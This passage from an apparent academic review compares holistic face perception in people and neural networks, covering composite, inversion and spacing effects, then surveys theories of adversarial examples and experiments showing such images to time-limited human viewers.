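ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 are transformers of the same type and size, and they are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. But SigLIP recognised both animals in 56 of the 72 pairs, while ViT-B/16 did so in only 17. The BagNets' low scores suggest that a model can't solve the task by looking at the joins between neighbouring pieces. Doshi and colleagues also gave the test to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, and the best models came close to the human score.

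Training methods that raise shape bias did little to raise the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on repainted photographs, networks that pass on only their strongest activations, and networks trained adversarially against attacks of increasing strength. Shape bias rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, but the Configural Shape Score stayed about the same. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

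A model can score low for reasons other than insensitivity to arrangement. The pictures are painted in black on a grey background, and a model that often fails to recognise such paintings will fail on many pairs. If its errors were independent, a model that recognised 49 per cent of the individual pictures would score about 24 per cent on pairs. SigLIP learned from images with accompanying text, and its training data may have included more paintings. It also classified each image by comparing it with the names of the animals, whereas the other models used a classifier for ImageNet categories.

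Two further experiments make it more likely that arrangement is what matters. Doshi and colleagues restricted the attention mechanism in DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking the nearby patches and leaving the distant ones made little difference. They also compared how models represent different pictures at each layer. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, a large model also trained on images and text, the representations of two pictures made of the same pieces were no more alike than those of two pictures made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67 per cent, shared pieces still made the representations more alike at the final layer.

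Some current object models are thus highly sensitive to how parts are arranged, so the general claim that "machines see only texture" is out of date. However, the anagrams test whether a model can tell a wolf from an elephant by the overall layout of the parts. The closest equivalent in faces is the first-order configuration, which all faces share, so it can't help a network tell people apart.

### The composite effect in face networks

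Akbari and Dobs (2025), in *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, tested three networks with the VGG-16 design. One was trained to recognize 423 categories of object, another was trained to identify 1,714 people, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Since the design was the same, any difference between them must come from what they had learned.

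They gave each network two composite faces with the same top half and different bottom halves. For each layer they took the two lists of activations and computed the cosine between them, as face recognition software does with embeddings. They did this once with the halves aligned and once with them misaligned. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, then

$$\text{composite index}=\cos(a_{\text{misaligned}},\,b_{\text{misaligned}})-\cos(a_{\text{aligned}},\,b_{\text{aligned}})$$

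The index is positive if a new bottom half changes the representation more when it is aligned with the top half than when it is misaligned, or shifted to one side. For example, a cosine of 0.80 for misaligned halves and 0.70 for aligned ones gives an index of 0.10.

Only the face-trained network showed a composite effect for faces. The effect was strongest in the later layers, and turning the faces upside down disrupted it. Line patterns, which can also produce a composite effect in people, produced one in both trained networks. That effect arose in earlier layers, and turning the patterns upside down did not change it. The untrained network showed no effect for either kind of picture, so the effect for faces did not arise simply because the aligned faces differed more as images.

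In this respect the face-trained network resembles people, and it also passes the test with inverted faces that psychologists require. But the cosine does not measure the same thing as the human task. The 29 people whom Akbari and Dobs also tested saw two composites one after the other and had to compare the top halves while ignoring the bottom halves. Nobody can give a network of this kind that instruction. Its representation covers the whole picture, so a lower cosine is not a mistake when the bottom halves differ. The network also doesn't have to remember the first picture, direct its attention or decide when two halves count as the same.

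The index could be positive even for a network that processed the two halves entirely separately. Suppose its embedding is the sum of one arrow for the top half and one for the bottom half, and the arrows for the top half and each of the two bottom halves are equally long and at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two composites is then 0.50 when the halves are aligned. If the network responds less to a mouth outside its usual position, so that misalignment makes the arrow for the bottom half half as long, the cosine rises to 0.80 and the index is 0.30, although neither half has affected how the network represents the other. Inversion might also reduce the index in such a network, because a network trained on upright faces may respond weakly to an upside-down mouth wherever it appears.

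Changing several parts at once and comparing the effect with changing them separately, as Brendel and Bethge did, would test more directly whether the halves interact. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, did something similar with a ResNet-101 they had trained to recognise 512 people. They blacked out the eyebrows, eyes, mouth or nose, alone and in combination. Accuracy averaged 86.5 per cent for intact faces and fell by 43.0 percentage points without the eyebrows, 30.1 without the eyes, 20.3 without the mouth and 14.5 without the nose. The eyebrows had the smallest mask but mattered most, as some earlier research on people had also found.

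Zhang and colleagues also found synergy between the features, which they interpret as holistic processing. This is plausible, but accuracy can suggest synergy even when the features have additive effects on the network's scores. If each lost feature lowers the score by the same amount, a network may still narrowly choose the right person after losing one feature but fail after losing a second. Applying the additive test to the scores would avoid this problem.

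### Spacing compared with parts

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) asked whether face networks respond to the spacing between features or only to the features themselves. They edited frontal photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with those of another woman. They then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as the one with close-set eyes and the one with wide-set eyes. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine between the two embeddings, so a higher value means the network represented the two versions more differently.

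Both networks responded to both kinds of edit, but more strongly to configuration. The effect was large, with the type of edit accounting for around 80 per cent of the relevant variance in each network (partial η² of 0.78 and 0.81). The mouth's position had the most influence. Although the networks had different designs and training photographs, the edits that affected one network most also tended to affect the other most (a correlation of 0.92).

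This result would mean little if the spacing changes were simply bigger. Strehle and colleagues had made each one just large enough to notice, without measuring it, so they checked by computing the same dissimilarity on the raw pixels. The spacing changes altered the pixels somewhat more than the exchanged features did, but not enough to explain the result. The dissimilarity caused by spacing increased from pixels to embeddings, while that caused by exchanged features stayed about the same.

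Cosines between pixels and cosines between embeddings are on different scales, so the size of the increase has no clear meaning. But a difference in scale should have affected both kinds of edit, and only one changed, so the networks seem to amplify spacing relative to features. Strehle and colleagues suggest that this comes from the task, because a face network must preserve the small differences in layout that separate similar people, while an object network must ignore most differences within a category.

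A network could be sensitive to spacing without processing faces holistically, because it could measure the distance from nose to mouth as a separate quantity, much as Bledsoe's early program did. The study did not test people on the same photographs, but earlier experiments that Strehle and colleagues cite found people about equally sensitive to spacing and to features in upright faces. The networks' greater sensitivity to spacing might therefore be another difference from people, unless it reflects the size of the edits.

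### Upside-down faces

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks much as Yin tested people, but with cups instead of houses and aeroplanes. The main network was VGG-Face, which had been trained to identify 2,622 people. The researchers retrained only its last layer, using upright photographs, to recognise 30 new people and 30 individual cups. They then tested it on other photographs of the same people and cups, both upright and inverted.

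Inversion reduced VGG-Face's accuracy much more for faces than for cups. AlexNet and VGG-16, which were trained on objects, did somewhat worse on inverted pictures in the same test, but not especially on faces. When Tian and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet trained on faces, it showed the inversion effect. VGG-16 and VGG-Face have the same design, so in both comparisons the difference came from the training.

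The errors, however, were unlike human errors. VGG-Face assigned 83 per cent of inverted faces to one of the cups. In its first two fully connected layers, the activation patterns for inverted faces were far more similar to those for cups than to those for upright faces. In the earlier of these layers, the correlation was 0.66 with cups and close to zero with upright faces. The object-trained AlexNet, by contrast, recognised 99.7 per cent of inverted faces as faces of some kind.

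Tian and colleagues take this as support for an old hypothesis that the brain processes inverted faces with its machinery for objects. But people can tell that an upside-down face is a face, and only have trouble saying whose it is. VGG-Face was trained only on faces, so it never had to learn what distinguishes them from other things. A simpler explanation is that upside-down faces, like cups, were unlike anything in its training data, and both ended up in the same region of its representation. People and networks can therefore have similar overall scores but fail in different ways.

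### Negatives and two-tone faces

Other unusual pictures produce a large gap between people and face networks even in the overall scores. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, used photographs of ten celebrities. They altered the photographs in four ways: by blurring them, by blurring them and reversing light and dark as in a photographic negative, by converting them to pure black and white, and by reversing these two-tone pictures as well. Psychologists call the two-tone versions Mooney faces. They often lack any clearly visible eyes or mouth, so a viewer has to interpret the patches of light and shadow together to find a face at all. The average accuracy was as follows:

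| Picture | People (%) | Networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Blurred, contrast reversed | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| Mooney | 76.2 | 37.5 |
| Mooney, contrast reversed | 53.1 | 18.0 |

People and networks recognised the blurred faces equally well. Blurring removes fine texture, which suggests that face networks don't depend mainly on it. Reversing the contrast keeps every edge and distance in place, yet it lowered the networks' accuracy by 72.5 percentage points and people's by 27.3. The networks must have relied heavily on which areas are lighter than others, a pattern that varies very little in ordinary photographs.

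The experiment cannot show how much of the gap between people and networks comes from how they process faces and how much from what they have learned. The human participants had seen many kinds of pictures over their lives, including drawings and posters, while the two networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, had learned from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Both networks are old designs, and a modern system trained on millions of faces might do better. Adding negatives and two-tone pictures to the training photographs would show how much of the gap is due to experience. Zhao and colleagues reported these results in a short conference abstract, which does not describe such a test.

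### Faces on which the models disagree

Recognition scores are a coarse way to compare people with networks. For a finer comparison, researchers can ask people how similar pairs of faces look and check whether a network's distances between the faces rank the pairs in the same order. Randomly chosen faces work poorly for this test because very different networks tend to rank them similarly. Two people whose heads differ in shape usually differ in colouring and texture too, so a network that measures any of these will predict people's judgments fairly well.

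*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) got around this with controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that models disagree about them. People then judge the images, and their answers contradict at least some of the models. The study compared six networks, all with the VGG-16 design. Two had learned to identify people, one from real photographs and one from computer-generated faces. Two were autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it, again one trained on photographs and one on generated faces. The fifth had learned inverse rendering, working out the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that produced a generated face. The sixth was an ordinary object-recognition network.

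The optimisation treats each model in turn as if it were the human participant. Let ξ be a set of face pairs and ỹᵐ the dissimilarities that model *m* assigns to them. A second copy of the same model, trained from a different random starting point, assigns the dissimilarities ŷᵐ, and a rival model *m′* assigns ŷᵐ′. The function ψ measures how well two sets of dissimilarities correlate. Leaving aside the choice of layer within each network, the value of a set of faces is

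$$U(\xi)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big[\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m})-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m'})\Big],\qquad f(x)=-e^{-10x}$$

where *p*(*m*) is the same for every model. The bracket is the margin by which a model's own copy predicts it better than the best rival does. The function *f* puts most weight on cases where the margin is negative or small. Raising a margin from −0.1 to 0.1 adds about 2.35 to *f*, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only about 0.32. Including the model's own copy in the calculation discourages faces on which even two copies of one model disagree, since those would reveal more about chance than about the models.

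Guo and colleagues started with random faces from a face generator. They computed how *U* changes with the generator's settings, then adjusted the settings in small steps to increase *U*, constraining the results to still look like faces. Attackers use a closely related calculation to make adversarial examples, but here the changes can be large and visible, and no answer is defined as correct in advance.

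The 864 participants judged 72 sets of faces, 12 people per set. On each trial, they arranged six pairs of faces on a vertical scale, from "same person" at the bottom to the most dissimilar pair at the top. Half of the sets were random and half were controversial. The sets came from three families: generated faces seen from the front, generated faces in varying poses, and photorealistic faces.

With random frontal faces, no model predicted people's rankings reliably better than any other. With controversial frontal faces, the identity network and the autoencoder trained on generated faces did worse than the other four models, even though the test faces were of that kind. With varying poses, the inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on photographs did best. With photorealistic faces, the identity network trained on photographs did best overall, and the object network matched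 it on the controversial sets.

When Guo and colleagues combined all the conditions, three models tied for best at predicting people's responses: inverse rendering, identity training on photographs and object training. None of the six models predicted people as well as the agreement between participants would allow, and for frontal faces the shortfall was larger with the controversial sets. No single layer of the networks predicted people best throughout, so no layer can be equated with the representation that people use.

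The object network's success is surprising because Akbari and Dobs found no composite effect for faces in an object-trained network with the same basic design. A network evidently doesn't need a composite effect to predict which faces people find similar, just as people don't need a strong one to recognise faces well.

### Similar answers from different features

A network could predict people's judgments perfectly and still use different information than people do. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, give the example of a network that classifies pictures of horses correctly because many of the horse pictures in its training set carry a watermark. To find out which features were used, they generated faces whose three-dimensional shape and surface texture they controlled exactly. Fourteen people rated how similar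 these faces were to four of their own colleagues. The researchers then used five networks to predict each person's ratings and tested how far the predictions depended on the same aspects of shape as the ratings did.

The two autoencoders represented three-dimensional shape best and also predicted people's ratings best, especially the one that had learned to reconstruct a frontal view from any pose. The three networks trained to separate or classify identities did worse, and the texture settings were of almost no use for predicting the ratings. But principal component analysis, the older way of compressing the pixels, came close to the autoencoders, so good predictions are weak evidence that a model works as people do.

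Autoencoders did much worse in the 2026 study by Guo and colleagues. One likely reason is that Daube and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each participant's ratings, which can give more weight to the parts of a model's representation that help predict those ratings. Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided such fitting. They also used a wider range of faces.

Human face perception is also only partly holistic. For *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked people which of two edited faces looked more like the original, and collected separate judgments about 20 attributes such as lip colour and the distance between the pupils. Face proportions and forehead height had more influence than mouth size or lip colour. Their model predicts a choice by adding up a contribution from each attribute, and it agreed with people in 87.0 per cent of cases. This final step includes no interactions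 between attributes, but some may enter earlier, because the network that estimates the attributes receives both whole faces.

Training on faces has produced a composite effect, an inversion effect and sensitivity to the spacing of features in neural networks, without any instruction to process faces as wholes. For these networks, it is therefore too simple to say that people process faces as wholes and machines process them feature by feature. The remaining differences are in which regularities the networks have learned and how far these extend beyond ordinary upright photographs.

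## Theories of why learned features can be exploited

Face networks learn whatever patterns help them tell their training photographs apart. Theories of adversarial examples try to explain why a change that people barely notice can so strongly affect the features a network has learned. Researchers developed these theories for object-recognition networks or for artificial problems simple enough to analyze with algebra, so applying them to faces needs a separate argument.

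### Small changes that add up

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out, an attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score in the same direction. With *n* values, weights *w* and an average absolute weight of *m*, the score shifts by

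$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

Each pixel value still changes by only ε, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

The ArcFace crop has 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, which makes *n* = 37,632 inputs. If the weights all have the same size *m*, random changes of ε up or down mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by ε*m*√*n*. This is 194 times less than the ε*mn* an attacker can achieve by choosing the direction of each change. On the scale from 0 to 255, random changes would have to be about 194, enough to ruin the picture, to move the score as far as an attacker's changes of 1. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against a change too small to see.

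Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, although people can still read such digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear around one particular image and make a single step of size ε against the correct answer:

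$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

The difference between two classes can also add up over thousands of pixels, and the linear argument doesn't explain why the attacker's shift should exceed it. If the classes differ strongly in each pixel that matters, a small ε won't change the classification. The attack works when a model depends on many pixels that each differ only slightly between the classes.

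### An accurate classifier that fails

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem of this kind. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature, also +1 or −1, equals the label 95 per cent of the time. The other features are very weak. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2 per cent of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is wrong in only 0.13 per cent of cases.

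An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift all the weak ones against the label. Their means go from 0.03 to −0.03, and the mean of the sum goes from 300 to −300:

| Classifier uses | Accuracy before the attack (%) | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| The sum of all 10,000 weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| The robust feature | 95 | 95 |

A change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1, so the robust feature is as reliable as before.

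Tsipras and colleagues prove that no way of combining the features avoids the problem. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can be right on at most 19δ of the attacked examples, so one with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy is right on at most 19 per cent of them. The robust feature is wrong in 5 per cent of ordinary examples, and a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak features there. But the attack creates the same disagreement between the features in the 95 per cent of examples where the robust feature is right. A rule that classifies the ordinary 5 per cent correctly therefore gets the attacked 95 per cent wrong, and the factor of 19 is the ratio of 95 to 5.

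Whether the classifier is making a mistake is debatable. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. In the unattacked data, an example with a robust feature of +1 and weak features that sum to −300 would have the label −1 with odds of about 3.5 million to one. The classifier's answer therefore follows correctly from the evidence, and it is an error only if we assume that the attack left the true label unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for a photograph, because people still see the same person.

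This trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the classes in standard image collections are well separated, and concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues allow for this, but note that a network may rely on fragile features even when an accurate and robust alternative exists.

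### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, researchers first needed a definition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

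$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the artificial problem, the attack changes each weak feature's correlation with the label from 0.03 to −0.03, but reduces the robust feature's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.84. These definitions don't depend on what a feature looks like, so the shape of an ear and a faint pattern across the whole picture can both qualify.

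Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with the correct labels.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target category and altered the pixels slightly until the network chose that category.
3. They gave the altered photograph the target category as its label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
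4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
5. They tested the new network on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

In one version the target category was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. The accuracy on untouched test photographs was as follows:

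| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result for the fixed rule is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would have called dogs cats and failed on almost every test photograph. The new network scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent, so it must have learned something from the small alterations that also helps to recognise real cats. If the alterations had exploited only accidental quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing from them about untouched photographs.

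This could also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration made to fool one should also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed-rule labels. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled a normally trained network of that design.

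### Bugs as well as features

In a reply to this experiment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. A simple linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the test photographs after training on the pictures with random labels, so such traces could explain part of the original random-label result. With the fixed-rule labels it reached only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. The fixed-rule version is therefore the stronger evidence, even though its accuracy in the original experiment was lower.

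The original relabelling experiment may not have needed altered pictures. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures got 49.7 per cent of the test photographs right. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the original experiment is a special case of copying one network into another. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accept that features pass from one network to the other, but reply that the copy could work on real photographs only if those features were useful there.

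Nakkiran (2019) provides the most important qualification in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for alterations that would fool one network while ten others trained on the same task still answered correctly. These examples fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the standard method. A network trained on them, with target labels set by a fixed rule, classified only 2.5 per cent of the original test photographs correctly. An attacker with full access to a network can therefore exploit quirks that no other network shares. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They point out that the examples that were useless for training also failed to transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

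Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. He trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Overall brightness would have been a very robust guide. But memorising the wrong labels made the network so sensitive that changes of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, could reverse almost all its answers. Stopping training early avoided this.

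Non-robust features may be useful only to networks trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them with and without labels. On a reduced version of ImageNet, training with labels on the non-robust pictures gave 64.5 per cent of the accuracy achieved with ordinary pictures. For a diffusion model, the figure was 14.1 per cent with the non-robust pictures and 86.1 per cent with the robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts. They also question how robust the robust features are, because networks that learned from them without labels were easy to fool. Their criticism makes little practical difference to face recognition, because networks like ArcFace learn from labels, and an attacker could use a shortcut that all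 such networks share just as well as a real feature.

### Geometry and lack of data

Some theories attribute adversarial examples to the enormous number of possible images, whatever features a model uses. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies an artificial task in which a network must tell whether a point lies on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to a point in that class.

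For example, suppose one class fills half of a sphere of radius 1 in 37,632 dimensions, the number of values in the ArcFace crop. A random point's position along any one axis is typically only about 1/√37,632, or 0.005, from zero. Nearly all points are therefore close to the boundary between the halves, and 99.9 per cent are either in the class or within about 0.016 of it. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

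But photographs of faces are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these distances may not apply to them. The proof also holds for any way of dividing the sphere into classes, including one a person might use, so it can't explain why software is more vulnerable than people. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation either. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures, which had as many pixels as the originals, produced a fairly robust network.

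Another possibility is that networks are trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove for a simple artificial problem that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary learning in that problem needs the same number of examples regardless of the number of dimensions, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimensions. More data should therefore help in some cases. But in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data.

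### Networks that ignore too much

All these attacks exploit a network that is too sensitive to something people ignore. A network can also be too insensitive to something people notice. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. If *f* is the network and *o* is the judgement of a person, the two kinds of adversarial example *x′* made from an image *x* satisfy

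$$\text{too sensitive: } f(x')\neq f(x),\ o(x')=o(x)\qquad\text{too invariant: } f(x')=f(x),\ o(x')\neq o(x)$$

To find examples of excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an object-recognition network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers without losing any information, then classifies the image using only 1,000 of them, one per category. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them the same category probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as standard ones. A gradient-based search found nearly the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

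They partly blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the category but not for using all of it. ArcFace's loss is a form of cross-entropy with a margin, so the criticism could apply to it too. A face network that had learned to identify people mainly by their eyebrows might accept a stranger with similar eyebrows. Of these theories, this one is closest to the contrast between parts and wholes.

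*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to examples of excessive invariance. A network that learns to ignore every change below a certain size may also ignore small changes that alter what people see.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

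More recent explanations focus on how a network stores what it has learned. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. When it measures one feature, it then picks up a little of the others. Let *a*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* and *v*ᵢ its direction, with length 1. The reading for feature *j* is

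$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

In an ordinary image most features are absent, so the sum on the right is small. An attacker can choose many features whose contributions to the sum have the same sign and activate each one slightly. For instance, ArcFace training has to fit about 85,000 identity directions into 512 dimensions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.04, which is typical for random ones, activating one at a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.004 to the reading for the other, but a hundred such contributions add 0.4.

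Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the directions of their features alone. A standard search found almost the same attacks, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in vision transformers that they had forced to compress their representations. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability, and that this explanation complements the other theories.

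Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, a real object-recognition network, they had only an indirect measure, by which robust versions seemed to have less superposition. They could not vary the superposition in such a network to test whether its robustness changed. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. The alterations may combine many useful but unrelated features that interfere with the target category, rather than contain a faint pattern typical of that category.

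### What holistic perception would have to do

None of these theories involves holistic perception. They explain how a network can be vulnerable and mostly assume that people are not. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. Connecting the theories to faces requires the added premise that integrating the parts of a face makes a viewer insensitive to small, coordinated changes.

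Combining a lot of evidence doesn't have this effect by itself. In the artificial problem, the classifier that pools 10,000 features fails, while the one that relies on a single strong feature withstands the attack. Ignoring fine differences in strength doesn't help either. If each weak feature counted only as +1 or −1, the majority would be right 99.2 per cent of the time before the attack and 0.8 per cent after it.

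In holistic perception, each part of a face affects how the others look, so the parts are not simply added up like votes. This could make a viewer easier to fool, because integration spreads the influence of a local change to the rest of the face, as the composite effect shows. People in the composite experiments saw mismatched halves as a new face, rather than noticing that one half didn't fit and discounting it.

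A more promising argument is that the whole face contains properties that are hard to alter, such as the distance between the eyes. Changing that distance means changing many pixels by a large amount, so it is a robust property of the image. However, a viewer still has to estimate the distance from the pixels, and an attack might disturb the estimate without moving the eyes. Strehle and colleagues found that face networks respond strongly to spacing, so if attackers can fool such networks, sensitivity to spacing isn't enough to protect against attacks.

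Integration has a clearer advantage against excessive invariance. If a network relies on a few features, an attacker can copy those and leave the rest of the face unchanged. A viewer who takes in the whole face should notice the difference. This protects people from accepting a visibly different face, but not necessarily from changes they can't see.

People may resist small perturbations for reasons other than holistic perception. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that they may miss non-robust features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they can't grasp fine patterns spread across an entire image. These limits should apply about as much to upside-down faces as to upright ones, whereas inversion largely removes holistic perception. If holistic perception protects people, the same perturbation should therefore reduce their accuracy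 more for inverted faces than for upright ones, after allowing for inverted faces being harder to recognise anyway.

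## Experiments that show adversarial images to people

Theories of adversarial examples mostly assume that people are not fooled. Several research teams have tested this by showing people such images, usually of animals and objects. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "people are affected too" can mean three different things. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a network classifies it as a dog. A person might perceive the change, meaning that it influences what they see or choose, even if they couldn't describe it. If asked how a machine classified the picture, they might guess "dog". Or they might mistake the cat for a dog themselves, and only this error would make them vulnerable in the way a network is.

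### A glimpse of the picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made mistakes more likely by giving people very little time. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast noise. They then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

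The researchers computed each perturbation against ten object-recognition networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They gave some of the networks an initial layer that blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the human eye does. This made the attack less likely to rely on detail that people can't see. The perturbation budget was 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is large enough for people to notice.

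Any noise of this size might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version contains the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images, while the unflipped version succeeded against them 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

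People also made more errors with the proper attack than with the flipped one, but the difference was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same data again as their first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the proper attack than with the flipped noise.

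These errors are weak evidence that people were making the machine's mistake. People had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who got a cat wrong for any reason had to say "dog". The perturbation might have covered the cat's ears, which the flipped version left visible. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the test with cats and dogs and no time limit. People still misclassified 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls.

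Another condition in the original experiment deals with this problem by leaving out the right answer. For example, people saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbation must have contained something dog-like that people picked up. But because "aeroplane" was not an option, this result does not show that people mistook the aeroplane for a dog.

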